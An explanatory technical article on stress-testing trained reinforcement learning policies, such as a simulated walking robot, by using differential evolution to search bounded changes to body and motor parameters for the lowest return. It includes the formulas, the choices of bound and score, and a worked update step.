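# Finding Worst-Case Environment Parameters for Trained Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differential Evolution

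## What the search looks for and why it needs no gradients

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps an agent's observations to actions and is now almost always a neural network. Such policies often do well in the simulator they were trained in but fail in one whose physics differ only slightly. To find out how badly a trained policy can fail, an engineer can keep it fixed, change simulator parameters (such as a limb length, a mass or a friction coefficient) within agreed limits, and look for the combination under which the policy receives the least reward. Differential evolution, an optimisation algorithm from the 1990s, is one method for this search.

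An example is Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. Its seven parts are a torso and, on each side, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The policy receives joint angles and speeds and sets the motor torques. An episode is one run from reset to termination. Gymnasium, the library that now maintains the robot, limits episodes to 1,000 timesteps by default. An episode ends early if the walker falls. The older documentation of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, defines a fall as the torso's height leaving the range 0.8 to 2 or its angle leaving the range −1 to 1 radian. The reward at each step is a bonus for staying up, plus an amount for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode. It varies between episodes because the starting position is slightly random and the policy may also choose its actions at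 random, so the quantity to study is the mean, called the expected return.

An environment parameter is a number that sets how the simulated world behaves. Examples include the walker's seven lengths, its masses and the friction of the ground. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) lets the torso mass range from 0.1 to 5.0, against a nominal 3.53. The policy observes none of these numbers. In *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*, Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) made much smaller changes. They multiplied the length of part i by 1 + δᵢ, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The vector δ is the perturbation and ε is its bound. At ε = 0.05, they found a set of lengths that cut the walker's average return by 82 per cent.

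### One policy, three questions

J(π, δ) is the expected return of policy π in the world with perturbation δ. At the nominal settings, the expected return is J(π, 0), which is the number a training curve shows. If the lengths vary at random within the bound, the policy's average return is the mean of J(π, δ) over random draws of δ. Its worst expected return is the minimum of J(π, δ) over all δ within the bound.

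The average return can be far higher than the minimum. Suppose, for example, that the walker falls only when two particular lengths are in the top tenth of their ranges and two others are in the bottom tenth. The minimum is then the return from a fall. But only about one in 10,000 uniformly random bodies meets that condition, so the average hardly changes, and a test on a few hundred random bodies will most likely miss the fall.

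Someone who trains for robustness wants the policy whose worst world is least bad:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\pi,\delta), \qquad J(\pi,\delta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]$$

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest component of δ, T is the number of steps in the episode, and r_t is the reward at step t. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the search for the worst world the inner problem and the choice of policy the outer one. They note that training on randomly varied worlds, known as domain randomisation, optimises the average instead. Testing a finished policy removes the outer problem because π is fixed. This leaves an ordinary minimisation over δ, with seven unknowns for the walker. Any δ the search finds gives an upper limit on the true minimum, so the worst case is at least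 that bad.

The formula keeps δ constant for a whole episode. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives two situations that fit this assumption: mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing error, and a single arm that ages too slowly to change within an episode. The formulation in Herremans and colleagues, which is common in the theory, allows a stronger adversary that can pick the worst transition separately for every state and action. That is too pessimistic for a walker with a bent shin, because the length of its leg does not change between strides.

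### Why the gradient is missing or misleading

With seven unknowns and a smooth function, the obvious tool would be gradient descent: compute how J changes with each length, step downhill, repeat. Reinforcement learning itself runs on gradients, so it may seem odd that the test cannot. But the gradients of training are derivatives with respect to the policy's own weights. Bolland, Boukas and colleagues (2020), in *Jointly Learning Environments and Control Policies with Projected Stochastic Gradient Ascent*, describe how the classic algorithm, REINFORCE, obtains them: sample episodes, differentiate the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to its actions, and weight the result by the reward collected. Nobody has to differentiate the physics. Limb lengths act only through the physics, so for them this shortcut is closed. (It reopens if one searches over a probability distribution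 of bodies, which is again a method that uses only returns.)

Often the simulator provides no derivatives. It may be a compiled program without an interface for them, or a vendor's product that returns only a score. Azakami and colleagues ruled out gradient descent because the return comes from a physical simulation. That reason was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Walker2d, has a version called MJX that supports automatic differentiation. The resulting gradient may still not be useful for a walking robot.

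With the random numbers fixed, the survival bonus is a count of the steps before a fall. As a leg grows by fractions of a millimetre, the count stays the same, then jumps, perhaps by one and perhaps by several hundred. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) analyses the simplest function of this kind, a step from 0 to 1, with Gaussian noise added to the input. The expected value rises smoothly, so its true slope is positive. Yet every sampled derivative is exactly zero, so their average and variance are also zero, and the user cannot tell from the samples that the estimate is wrong. Rounding the step into a steep ramp does not fix this, because nearly all samples still give zero while a rare one gives an enormous slope, and a modest batch will probably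 contain only zeros.

Foot contacts can also make gradients unreliable. MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a force that grows with the overlap, and realistic contact requires that force to be stiff. In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) simulated throwing simple shapes onto a surface in MJX. At the default timestep of 0.002 seconds, both the result of the throw and the computed gradient oscillated rapidly as they varied the initial velocity. They traced the error to the size of the timestep and largely removed it with a scheme that shortens the step during contact. This scheme does not help when two bodies never touch. They exert no force on each other, so the gradient gives no information about a collision that a slightly longer foot would have caused.

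A walker also strikes the ground repeatedly. By the chain rule, the derivative of its final state with respect to a limb length contains products of up to 999 matrices, one for each later timestep, and small disturbances can grow over those steps. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this growth in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, using a simulated chain of masses and springs. When the chain bounced repeatedly between two walls, the spread of the derivative across almost identical launches grew about seventyfold between step 40 and step 1,300. With one wall and one bounce, the spread stayed roughly constant. In a separate test, they switched the arithmetic from double to single precision. After 80 steps, this had changed the quantity they were minimising by about two parts in ten thousand, but had turned the gradient by about 38 degrees. After 320 steps, the gradient had turned by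 about 61 degrees. At 80 steps, the rounding would have had little effect on an optimiser that used only the score.

Suh and colleagues studied small systems and optimised controls, whereas the search here varies bodies. But the derivative is taken through the same dynamics in both cases, and a walker has all the features that caused the problems.

One can still estimate the gradient by nudging one length at a time and rerunning the simulation. For the walker, each gradient takes eight scores, each averaged over noisy episodes, and dividing the difference between two noisy scores by a small nudge magnifies the noise. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, tried this on a four-legged robot and found weaker perturbations than they did with differential evolution.

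A black-box search needs no derivatives. The optimiser proposes a δ, the simulator runs a number of episodes with it, and the optimiser receives only their average return. The search doesn't need access to the policy's network either, so the same code can test a policy of any architecture or even a hand-written controller. However, it requires many episodes and is not guaranteed to find the lowest possible return.

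### Where differentiable simulators change this

Some systems do have a useful gradient. Bolland and colleagues assumed known, differentiable equations of motion and rewards, and computed the gradient of expected return with respect to environment parameters for a mass on a damped spring, a small off-grid power system and a drone. They used the gradient to design better systems, but following it in the opposite direction would lead towards worse ones. None of the three systems involves feet hitting the ground.

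The number of parameters also affects whether gradients are worth using. Differentiating backwards through a simulation takes a small, fixed multiple of the simulation's own computation, however many parameters there are, though Shu and colleagues stress that it can need a lot of memory. This saves little computation when the parameters are seven limb lengths, but it may be reason enough to use gradients when every element of a soft body has its own stiffness, provided that the motion is smooth and the episode short.

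Legged robots are harder to classify. Soft contact gives smooth gradients, but according to *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026), too much softness distorts the forces between foot and ground, which matter for transfer to hardware. Its method makes the contact stiffer again and steadies the gradient by averaging over small random variations. Paulus and colleagues keep the simulated motion realistic and add artificial forces between separated bodies only when they compute the gradient. Their simulation step takes the model's parameters as an input, so it could in principle supply gradients for limb lengths. Anyone who uses these gradients to find limb lengths on which the policy does badly should score them again in the unmodified simulator, because the gradients are computed in a slightly different one.

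### Origin of the method

Storn and Price first described differential evolution in a technical report (1995). In a later journal article (1997), they wrote that they wanted a method that could minimise nonlinear, non-differentiable functions with many local minima, needed few settings, and could spread its work over many computers. They had in mind tasks such as circuit design, where a single evaluation may take minutes or hours. Their central idea was to shift one candidate solution by the scaled difference between two others chosen at random from the population.

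Some twenty years later, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used the method to attack neural networks in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changing a single pixel of a photograph. Each candidate consisted of the pixel's two coordinates and three colour values, and its score was a class probability reported by the classifier. Changing one pixel was enough to change the label of 68 per cent of the test images in a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and 16 per cent of those in ImageNet, whose images are larger. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) extended the idea to several pixels and described the one-pixel attack as the only known earlier work of its kind. In 2022 a group at Chiba University in Japan applied differential evolution to legged robots in two papers. Azakami and colleagues varied the length and thickness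 of body parts, and Otomo and colleagues varied the torques of the motors.

### Bodies, observations and actions

Many attacks on reinforcement learning policies falsify the observations, as Otomo and colleagues point out. Observations, such as pixels, are inputs to the network, so an attacker who has the network can differentiate through it. The size of a robot's shin is not an input, and this affects which methods an attacker can use. Enlarging the shin leaves the observations truthful but changes the movement that the same torque produces.

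Although torques are the policy's actions, scaling them by a constant is equivalent to changing an environment parameter, so the search can treat the scaling like a limb length. Otomo and colleagues multiplied the signal to motor i by 1 + δᵢ and kept δᵢ fixed over time, as a modelling error or a physical fault would. If a motor with gain kᵢ turns a signal aᵢ into a force kᵢaᵢ, the scaled signal produces kᵢ(1 + δᵢ)aᵢ, the same force that the original signal would produce in a motor with gain kᵢ(1 + δᵢ). According to a comment in Debian's copy of *MjActuator.cs*, a file from MuJoCo's source code, the gain scales only the force and leaves moment arms and velocities unchanged. A disturbance that varies from step to step would instead need a value for every step.

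Scaling the control signal can differ from changing the motor's strength in two ways. First, MuJoCo can clip control signals to a permitted range, so a signal scaled up before clipping may produce less torque than a stronger motor would. Second, Otomo and colleagues computed the reward from the scaled signal, so each motor's contribution to the penalty for large torques is multiplied by (1 + δᵢ)², or 2.25 at their largest setting of 0.5. Changing the gain would leave the penalty for the same signal unchanged. Part of a measured drop in return may therefore come from the larger penalty rather than from worse walking.

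Both Chiba papers use the term "attack", which comes from the literature on image classifiers, but they mainly concern engineers who want to find faults before a robot falls. Azakami and colleagues mention oxidised metal, matter stuck to the surface and dents from collisions, while Otomo and colleagues mention modelling error, noise and physical failure. The worst δ found shows an engineer which parts to measure and which tolerances to tighten. A saboteur could use the same information, but would need a faithful simulator, a copy of the policy to run in it, and enough time alone with the robot to make a change such as shortening a leg.

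## Choosing the parameters, the bound and the quantity to minimise

A search can only find failures that depend on the parameters it is allowed to change, so the engineer starts by listing the parameters to vary. Some can be left out because they have no influence. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of training in varied simulators, gives the mass of an idealised rolling ball as an example of such a parameter, and the length of a pendulum that a controller must balance as one that matters a great deal. The engineer can check a parameter by moving it alone to each end of its range and rerunning the policy. A large drop in return shows that the parameter matters, but a parameter that causes no drop may still do harm in combination with others.

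One entry on the list may also change several physical quantities. When Azakami and colleagues thickened the walker's parts, the robot also became heavier. At constant density, a cylinder that is 5 per cent thicker weighs about 10 per cent more, so we cannot tell from the return alone whether the added width or the added weight lowered it.

### Scaling the changes

In vector form, Azakami and colleagues' scaling of each part by 1 + δᵢ is

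$$\mathbf{b}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\delta}\odot\mathbf{b}$$

Here **b** holds the nominal values and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. A δᵢ of 0.05 adds 2 cm to a 40 cm thigh and 1 cm to a 20 cm foot, so the same ε can apply to parts of different sizes, and to both lengths and masses. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales body masses for the same reason, since adding a fixed number of kilograms would be a different relative change on each robot.

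A multiplicative change has no effect on a parameter whose nominal value is zero, as it may be for the slope of the ground, a sensor's bias or a sideways shift of the torso's centre of mass. Such parameters need an additive change, bᵢ + sᵢδᵢ, where sᵢ is a step in the parameter's own units. Setting sᵢ = bᵢ gives the multiplicative form, so one vector δ can hold both kinds of change. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both in training, varying link masses by 5 per cent and centres of mass by 1 cm. *HiFAR* (2025), on humanoids that get up after a fall, also uses both, with wider ranges for the torso than for other parts. Choosing each sᵢ requires a judgement about which faults count as equally large, and a poor choice can make one parameter look dangerous merely because it was allowed to vary more.

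Some ranges are too wide for either form. The humanoid walking study varies joint damping from 0.2 to 5. On a linear scale, values below 1 take up only a sixth of that range, so only a few random starting candidates would have weak damping. If the search varies the logarithm of the damping instead, those values take up half the range.

### Two ways to measure the size of δ

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

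Limiting the maximum norm, on the left, to ε gives a box, in which each parameter can vary over its full permitted range regardless of the others. Limiting the Euclidean norm, on the right, which is ordinary distance, gives a ball, in which the more one parameter changes, the less the others can.

Ant, the four-legged robot in the study by Otomo and colleagues, has eight motors. With ε = 0.05, all eight are off by 5 per cent at a corner of the box, and the Euclidean length of δ is √8 × 0.05, or 0.141. A ball of radius 0.05 excludes that fault. It allows one motor to be off by 5 per cent if the other seven are exact, but if all eight are off equally, each can be off by at most 1.8 per cent. The ball fills only 1.6 per cent of the box's volume. A ball large enough to reach the corners would let a single motor be off by 14 per cent.

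The box suits parts that an inspector checks one by one, because all eight can pass even if each is at its limit. The ball suits independent errors that cluster around zero, because eight large errors are unlikely to occur at once. Both Chiba papers use the box. A ball of radius 0.05 would have excluded the changes in the walker's lengths that cut the return by 82 per cent, since their Euclidean norm is about 0.10. The box is also simple to enforce, because the program can clip each component separately.

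### Setting ε

Choosing ε requires knowledge of the hardware, and its value differs greatly between limbs and motors. ISO 2768 gives default tolerances for dimensions that have none specified on the drawing. (The British edition, BSI's *General tolerances* (1993), is current but under review.) For lengths between 120 and 400 mm, Xometry's *ISO 2768 General Tolerances Calculator* lists ±0.5 mm in the medium class and ±2.5 mm in the coarsest. The thigh of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, is 300 mm long according to *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), so the medium tolerance is 0.17 per cent of its length. An ε of 0.05 would allow 15 mm, thirty times as much. The errors of a leg's parts can add up, but a 5 per cent change in length more plausibly represents damage, a wrong part or a mistake in the simulator's model.

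Motors vary far more. Kollmorgen's *Technical Data Terminology* allows a tolerance of ±10 per cent on the company's servo-motor data. Heat adds to this variation. The maxon catalogue *Product Range 2024/25* puts the loss of magnet strength at 75 °C at 0.5 to 5 per cent, depending on the material. Because heat only weakens the magnet, a range such as −0.15 to +0.10 may describe a motor's gain better than a symmetrical one. The largest setting in Otomo and colleagues, 0.5, is well beyond ordinary variation and closer to a partial failure.

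Measurements on several units are better evidence than a catalogue. In *SPACE* (2026), Lee, Jeon and colleagues replayed one set of recorded commands on two robot arms of the same model. The arm used for the recording strayed from the recorded path by 6.3 mm, and the other by 32.6 mm. A policy trained by imitating demonstrations on the first arm succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts on that arm and 18 per cent on the second. They attribute the difference to wear, manufacturing variation and set-up details such as cable tension. *Physical Atari* (2026) moved policies between robots that play video games with a joystick. The transferred Pong policy moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

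Two arms are a small sample, and a path error does not give a range for a parameter. To find that range, the engineer has to fit the simulator's parameters to each unit and compare the results. *Towards bridging the gap* fits them by moving a suspended robot's joints for 20 to 40 seconds and adjusting joint inertia, damping, friction, position offsets and a delay until the simulated motion matches the real motion. One fitted set can work for several ANYmal units, though wear and firmware may cause small differences. In a test on a single motor with known inertia, the fit was within 2 per cent for the bare rotor but only within 15 per cent with a weight on a lever. Setting ε below the measurement error would assume that the engineer knows the parameters more precisely than the measurements allow.

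Such bounds leave out rarer events. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) gives large payload shifts and severe hardware degradation as conditions that fixed ranges miss. Adding the payload as a parameter with its own range is better than widening every range to cover it. Benchmarks for robust training often use very wide ranges. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, the mass of one of Ant's legs can rise from 0.04 to 3.0, or 75 times the nominal value. Such ranges may be fair for comparing training methods, but a failure at these extremes is weak evidence about a robot whose masses are known to within 5 per cent.

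Any single choice of ε is open to dispute, so a report should give results for several values. Azakami and colleagues used 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the walker's return fell clearly from 0.05 upwards, so the drop begins somewhere above 0.01. The same results also help check the search. A larger box contains every smaller one, so the true minimum cannot rise as ε grows. If the reported minimum rises by more than the noise, the search at the larger ε has missed a setting in its box with a lower return.

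### What to minimise

Both Chiba papers minimise the mean return, which can be computed in any environment, but a low return doesn't always mean that the walker fell. In Azakami and colleagues' version of Walker2d, the reward for each step is the forward speed plus 1, minus a torque penalty that this example leaves out. A walker that moves at speed 3 for 1,000 steps therefore gets a return of 4,000. Suppose one altered body shuffles at speed 0.2 for all 1,000 steps and gets 1,200, while another walks at speed 3, falls after 350 steps and gets 1,400. A search for the lowest return would report the shuffling body and discard the one that falls.

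Ranking policies by speed also gave a different order from ranking them by falls in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026). In simulation, a policy that averaged 2.41 metres per second survived 95 per cent of runs, and one that averaged 2.58 survived 91 per cent. However, the slower policy's test was easier because it had no random variation.

The mean return can also stay high when a policy occasionally fails badly. If one episode in ten ends in an early fall with a return of 200 and the rest have returns of 4,000, the mean is still 3,620. A low quantile, such as the return that only 5 per cent of episodes fall below, would be 200. Estimates of a low quantile are noisy, though, because with 50 episodes per setting they depend on the two or three worst.

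An engineer who cares only about falls could minimise the policy's success rate, but this may give the search no guidance. If the probability of a fall is one in a thousand per episode, 50 episodes will all succeed about 95 per cent of the time, and the setting will then look as safe as one where the robot never falls. When all candidates tie, the search has no direction until it finds a failure by chance.

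The search also depends on how failure is defined. *CORE-RL* (2026) ran one policy for 10,000 episodes at each of nine settings, with two environment parameters at 0.75, 1.00 or 1.25. The policy failed its task in at most 0.02 per cent of episodes but broke its safety limit in 18 to 22 per cent. A search guided by task failure would have found almost no failures to guide it. The policy already broke its safety limit in 20 per cent of episodes at the middle setting, so the changes in parameters explain little of the safety failure rate. Anyone who reports a worst case should therefore also report the score at δ = 0.

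A safety margin, the smallest distance to a limit at any moment of the episode, gives the search more information. If a walker counts as fallen when its torso drops below 0.8, the margin is its lowest torso height minus 0.8. A body that dips to 0.85 scores 0.05 and one that stays above 1.1 scores at least 0.3, so the optimiser can rank them even though neither falls. However, someone has to choose the limits, and a graded score can sometimes lead the search away from failures.

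### The smallest change that breaks a requirement

With a margin, the engineer can turn the problem round: fix what counts as failure and look for the smallest change that causes it.

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Gamma(\delta)<0$$

Γ(δ) is the lowest margin in any episode that can occur under δ. The answer is a distance within which the policy always meets the requirement, so the user doesn't have to choose ε beforehand, but must still set an outer range for the search. A search gives only an upper limit on this distance, because a closer violation may exist.

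Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, posed this problem for physical systems controlled by software, using both conventional controllers and reinforcement learning policies. They wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, such as that a pole's angle and its cart's position always stay within limits. The logic turns each episode into a margin by taking the smaller value for "and" and the smallest value over time for "always". It can also express deadlines, such as stopping within three seconds, which are awkward to write as rewards.

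Their search has an outer layer that proposes a δ and an inner layer that looks for the episode with the lowest margin under that δ. The inner layer used CMA-ES, a black-box optimiser that samples from a normal distribution and adapts its shape. For the outer layer, they compared CMA-ES with uniform random sampling on twelve pairings of system and controller, each with two parameters. They ran each method three times, with 100 settings per run.

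Random sampling usually found more violations than CMA-ES, but CMA-ES found closer ones. For a simulated lunar lander with a learned policy, random sampling found 24 to 38 violations per run at a mean distance of 0.40 to 0.42, measured with normalised parameter ranges. CMA-ES found 19 to 30, at 0.18 to 0.26. In a cruise-control system with a conventional controller, where violations were rare, random sampling found one in 300 attempts and CMA-ES found five. Neither method found any in an engine's fuel-control system.

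Zhang and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES is more efficient at finding small violations, but they base this on the mean distance of all violations, whereas the problem here is to find the closest one. In the ten pairings with violations, CMA-ES found the closest violation over the three runs in seven and random sampling in three, with a gap of 0.04 or less in nine of the ten. The evidence for CMA-ES is stronger in their tests with three or four parameters, where it found the closest violation in all seven pairings. It did badly on a cart-and-pole system whose margin stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, which is the same difficulty that a failure rate causes. They also concede a weakness in the distance measure, since changing both a cart's mass and the force that pushes it at once can give a large distance while the motion stays much the same.

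A simpler approach is to add the distance to the margin and minimise the sum. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, compared this with their two-layer search, using 10,000 simulations for each. Minimising the sum found no violations for the lunar lander. On the four systems where both methods succeeded, the two-layer search always found a closer violation. It reduced the distance most on one driving task, from 0.143 to 0.102, and least on a water tank, from 0.299 to 0.296. The sum fails because a small change that barely breaks the requirement can score worse than a large change that breaks it badly. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues then guided the outer search with the similarity between the worst episodes in the nominal and altered systems. The closest violation found was nearer in four of six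 systems and further away in the other two.

Differential evolution can compare candidates by a rule instead of using the sum. It selects a violating candidate over a non-violating one, the smaller of two violating candidates, and the one with the lower margin when neither candidate is violating.

### Parameters that change during an episode

So far δ has stayed fixed within an episode. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes this as the usual assumption when researchers vary physical parameters. The assumption suits limb lengths better than joint friction. The humanoid walking study redraws friction, damping and masses about every half second during training, partly because MuJoCo's friction model is simpler than the friction in a real joint. It reports that this works much better than drawing them once per episode.

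*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) lets parameters drift by at most L per step, as when a pendulum's rod wears and stretches. With each range rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and L at 0.001, a parameter can cross its whole range in 1,000 steps. Three parameters over that many steps make 3,000 unknowns. Zouitine and colleagues trained a second policy, over 5 million steps, to choose the most harmful drift instead of searching for these unknowns directly. For fixed parameters, a grid of 1,000 settings with five episodes each was enough. Differential evolution can handle a slow drift if a few numbers describe it. For example, modelling each parameter's drift as a straight line between a start and an end value only doubles D.

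### Excluding impossible bodies

Some vectors in the box describe bodies that cannot exist, usually because of their moments of inertia, which measure how strongly a body resists being turned about an axis. *Multi-Contact Inertial Parameters Estimation and Localization in Legged Robots* (2024) gives the conditions: the mass must be positive, and each of the three principal moments must be smaller than the sum of the other two. According to *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026), simulators that model each link separately require these conditions. Small changes can violate them. For example, a slender rod might have principal moments of 0.1, 1 and 1. Raising one of the large moments by 5 per cent and lowering the other two by 5 per cent gives 0.095, 0.95 and 1.05, which no body can have because 1.05 exceeds 0.095 + 0.95 = 1.045.

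The easiest remedy is to vary shape and density and compute the mass and inertia from them. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses a more general method. It puts a link's mass, centre of mass and inertia in a four-by-four matrix, which describes a possible body whenever it is positive definite, and perturbs a triangular factor of that matrix. Multiplying the perturbed factor by its transpose gives a valid matrix, provided that the factor is still invertible. Alternatively, the program can test each candidate before simulating it and give impossible ones a score so high that the search discards them. Checking whether any policy could walk with a physically possible body requires a separate test.

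Other combinations are possible but unlikely. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then varying what remains uncertain using plausible ranges and dependencies between parameters. For example, a low battery weakens all of a robot's motors at once. To test for that fault, a single supply-voltage parameter can replace eight separate motor gains.

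## Running differential evolution step by step

Once the parameters, the bound and the score are chosen, the search takes a few dozen lines of code. Differential evolution keeps a population of NP candidate perturbations, all inside the box. It builds new candidates by combining existing ones, and each new candidate replaces the old one it is compared with if the policy does at least as badly under the new one.

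The steps below follow Otomo and colleagues. Azakami and colleagues used the same update for body shapes. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues also used it in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024), for policies trained only on recorded data. J̄(δ) is the average return over M episodes with perturbation δ.

1. Draw NP candidates at random, with every component uniform between −ε and ε:

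$$\delta^{(i)}_j\sim U(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon),\qquad i=1,\dots,NP,\quad j=1,\dots,D$$

2. Run M episodes with each candidate. Call the one with the lowest average return δ_best.

3. Take candidate i as the target. Pick two different candidates, r1 and r2, at random and form the mutant:

$$\mathbf{v}=\boldsymbol{\delta}_{\text{best}}+F\,(\boldsymbol{\delta}^{(r_1)}-\boldsymbol{\delta}^{(r_2)})$$

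4. Mix the mutant with the target to get the trial. Draw a random number ρⱼ between 0 and 1 for every component, and pick one component j* that must come from the mutant:

$$u_j=\begin{cases}v_j & \text{if }\rho_j\le CR\ \text{ or }\ j=j^*\\ \delta^{(i)}_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

5. Clip the trial to the box:

$$u_j\leftarrow\max(-\varepsilon,\ \min(\varepsilon,\ u_j))$$

6. Run M episodes with the trial to get J̄(**u**).

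7. If J̄(**u**) ≤ J̄(δ⁽ⁱ⁾), put the trial in the target's place. If J̄(**u**) is also below the lowest average so far, the trial becomes δ_best.

8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 with every candidate as the target. This completes one generation. After G generations, report δ_best.

This version is usually called DE/best/1/bin, because the mutant starts from the best candidate ("best"), adds one difference ("1"), and mixes with the target by binomial crossover ("bin"), which makes a separate random draw for each component. The forced component in step 4 avoids wasting simulation time on an exact copy of the target. Accepting ties in step 7 lets the population drift across flat regions, where many bodies get the same score. Versions of the algorithm that require a strict improvement can get stuck there.

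### One update by hand

Suppose there are three parameters, the lengths of the torso, the right thigh and the left thigh, with ε = 0.05, F = 0.8 and CR = 0.7. The four candidates involved are:

| Candidate | Torso | Right thigh | Left thigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ_best | 0.040 | −0.030 | 0.010 |
| r1 | 0.020 | 0.010 | −0.040 |
| r2 | −0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Target | −0.020 | 0.045 | 0.000 |

Subtracting r2 from r1 gives (0.030, −0.020, −0.060). Multiplying by 0.8 gives (0.024, −0.016, −0.048), and adding δ_best gives the mutant (0.064, −0.046, −0.038).

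For crossover, suppose the random draws are 0.31, 0.88 and 0.55, and the forced component is the first. The torso comes from the mutant, as it would even without being forced, because 0.31 is below 0.7. The right thigh keeps the target's 0.045 because 0.88 is above 0.7. The left thigh comes from the mutant because 0.55 is below 0.7. The trial is therefore (0.064, 0.045, −0.038), and clipping the torso to the bound gives (0.050, 0.045, −0.038).

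Suppose the simulator returns an average of 2,340 for the trial, compared with 2,910 for the target and 1,980 for δ_best (all three returns are invented). The trial replaces the target because its return is lower, but it does not become δ_best because 2,340 is higher than 1,980. If the trial had averaged 3,000, the program would have discarded it and kept the target.

The trial competes only with its own target. It would enter the population at 2,340 even if every other candidate already scored below 2,000. This slows the search a little, but it keeps a good candidate in one part of the box from immediately replacing mediocre ones elsewhere, which may be close to parameters with even lower scores.

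### Why the steps shrink by themselves

Nobody has to tell the algorithm how far to move. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the population, the random step in the mutation formula has covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big[F(\boldsymbol{\delta}^{(r_1)}-\boldsymbol{\delta}^{(r_2)})\big]=2F^2\,\Sigma$$

The candidates start spread evenly over a box of ±0.05, so each component has a standard deviation of 0.029. With F = 0.8, a typical step is 0.033, a third of the box's width. Once selection has narrowed the population to a cluster with a standard deviation of 0.002, a typical step is 0.0023. The search therefore moves from wide exploration to fine adjustment without a schedule for the step size.

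The steps also depend on how the population is spread out. If the surviving bodies all combine a long right thigh with a short left one, to varying degrees, then most of the new steps lengthen one thigh and shorten the other, because that is how the bodies differ. For the same reason, parameters with wider ranges get larger steps.

The drawback is that the population cannot regain lost variety. If all candidates agree on a component, every difference in that component is zero, so mutation can no longer change it. If they agree on every component, the search can make no further progress, even if it has not found the minimum.

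### When best/1 converges too early

Suppose the walker shuffles slowly over a large part of the box, with a return of about 1,500, and falls at once in a small region near one corner, with a return of 300. Everywhere else it walks well and gets 4,000. The best candidate of the first generation will probably be a shuffling one. Every mutant in the next generation is centred on it, and because the search minimises return, trials from the shuffling region replace the candidates that got 4,000 one by one. After some generations, the differences between candidates are too short for a mutant to reach the corner.

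Other mutation formulas reduce this risk by starting from a different candidate. The variant rand/1 starts from a random candidate, and current-to-best/1 (also called target-to-best/1) starts from the target and moves part of the way towards the best. The last two columns of the table give the mutants' variance before crossover, clipping and selection, as a multiple of the population's variance.

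| Variant | Mutant | F = 0.5 | F = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| best/1 | δ_best + F(δ_r1 − δ_r2) | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| current-to-best/1 | δ_target + F(δ_best − δ_target) + F(δ_r1 − δ_r2) | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| rand/1 | δ_r1 + F(δ_r2 − δ_r3) | 1.50 | 2.28 |

With rand/1, mutation always widens the population, and only selection narrows it. With best/1, mutation itself narrows the population when F is below about 0.71. Current-to-best/1 is a compromise between the two at F = 0.5, but at F = 0.8 it moves each target 80 per cent of the way to the best candidate and hardly differs from best/1.

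*Quantifying the Impact of Boundary Constraint Handling Methods on Differential Evolution* (Boks, Kononova and Wang, 2021) reports the largest comparison among these sources, covering 14 mutation formulas with two kinds of crossover on 24 standard test functions of 30 variables, with 100 runs per function. On the simplest group of functions, best/1 with binomial crossover improved quickly and then got stuck in local minima. Formulas in the current-to-best family did best with binomial crossover in four of the five groups. In the fifth, where the functions have many local minima and a clear overall shape, rand/1 and related formulas did best.

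These results transfer only partly, because each run had 300,000 evaluations of a noise-free function, whereas Azakami and colleagues ran about 1,400 trials in a walker search (a population of 14 over 100 generations). With so few trials, a formula that converges slowly may not converge at all, which is a fair argument for best/1. But best/1 depends heavily on one score, which may be low by luck when returns are noisy. Repeating the search with rand/1 is a sensible precaution. If rand/1 finds a clearly lower return, best/1 stopped too early.

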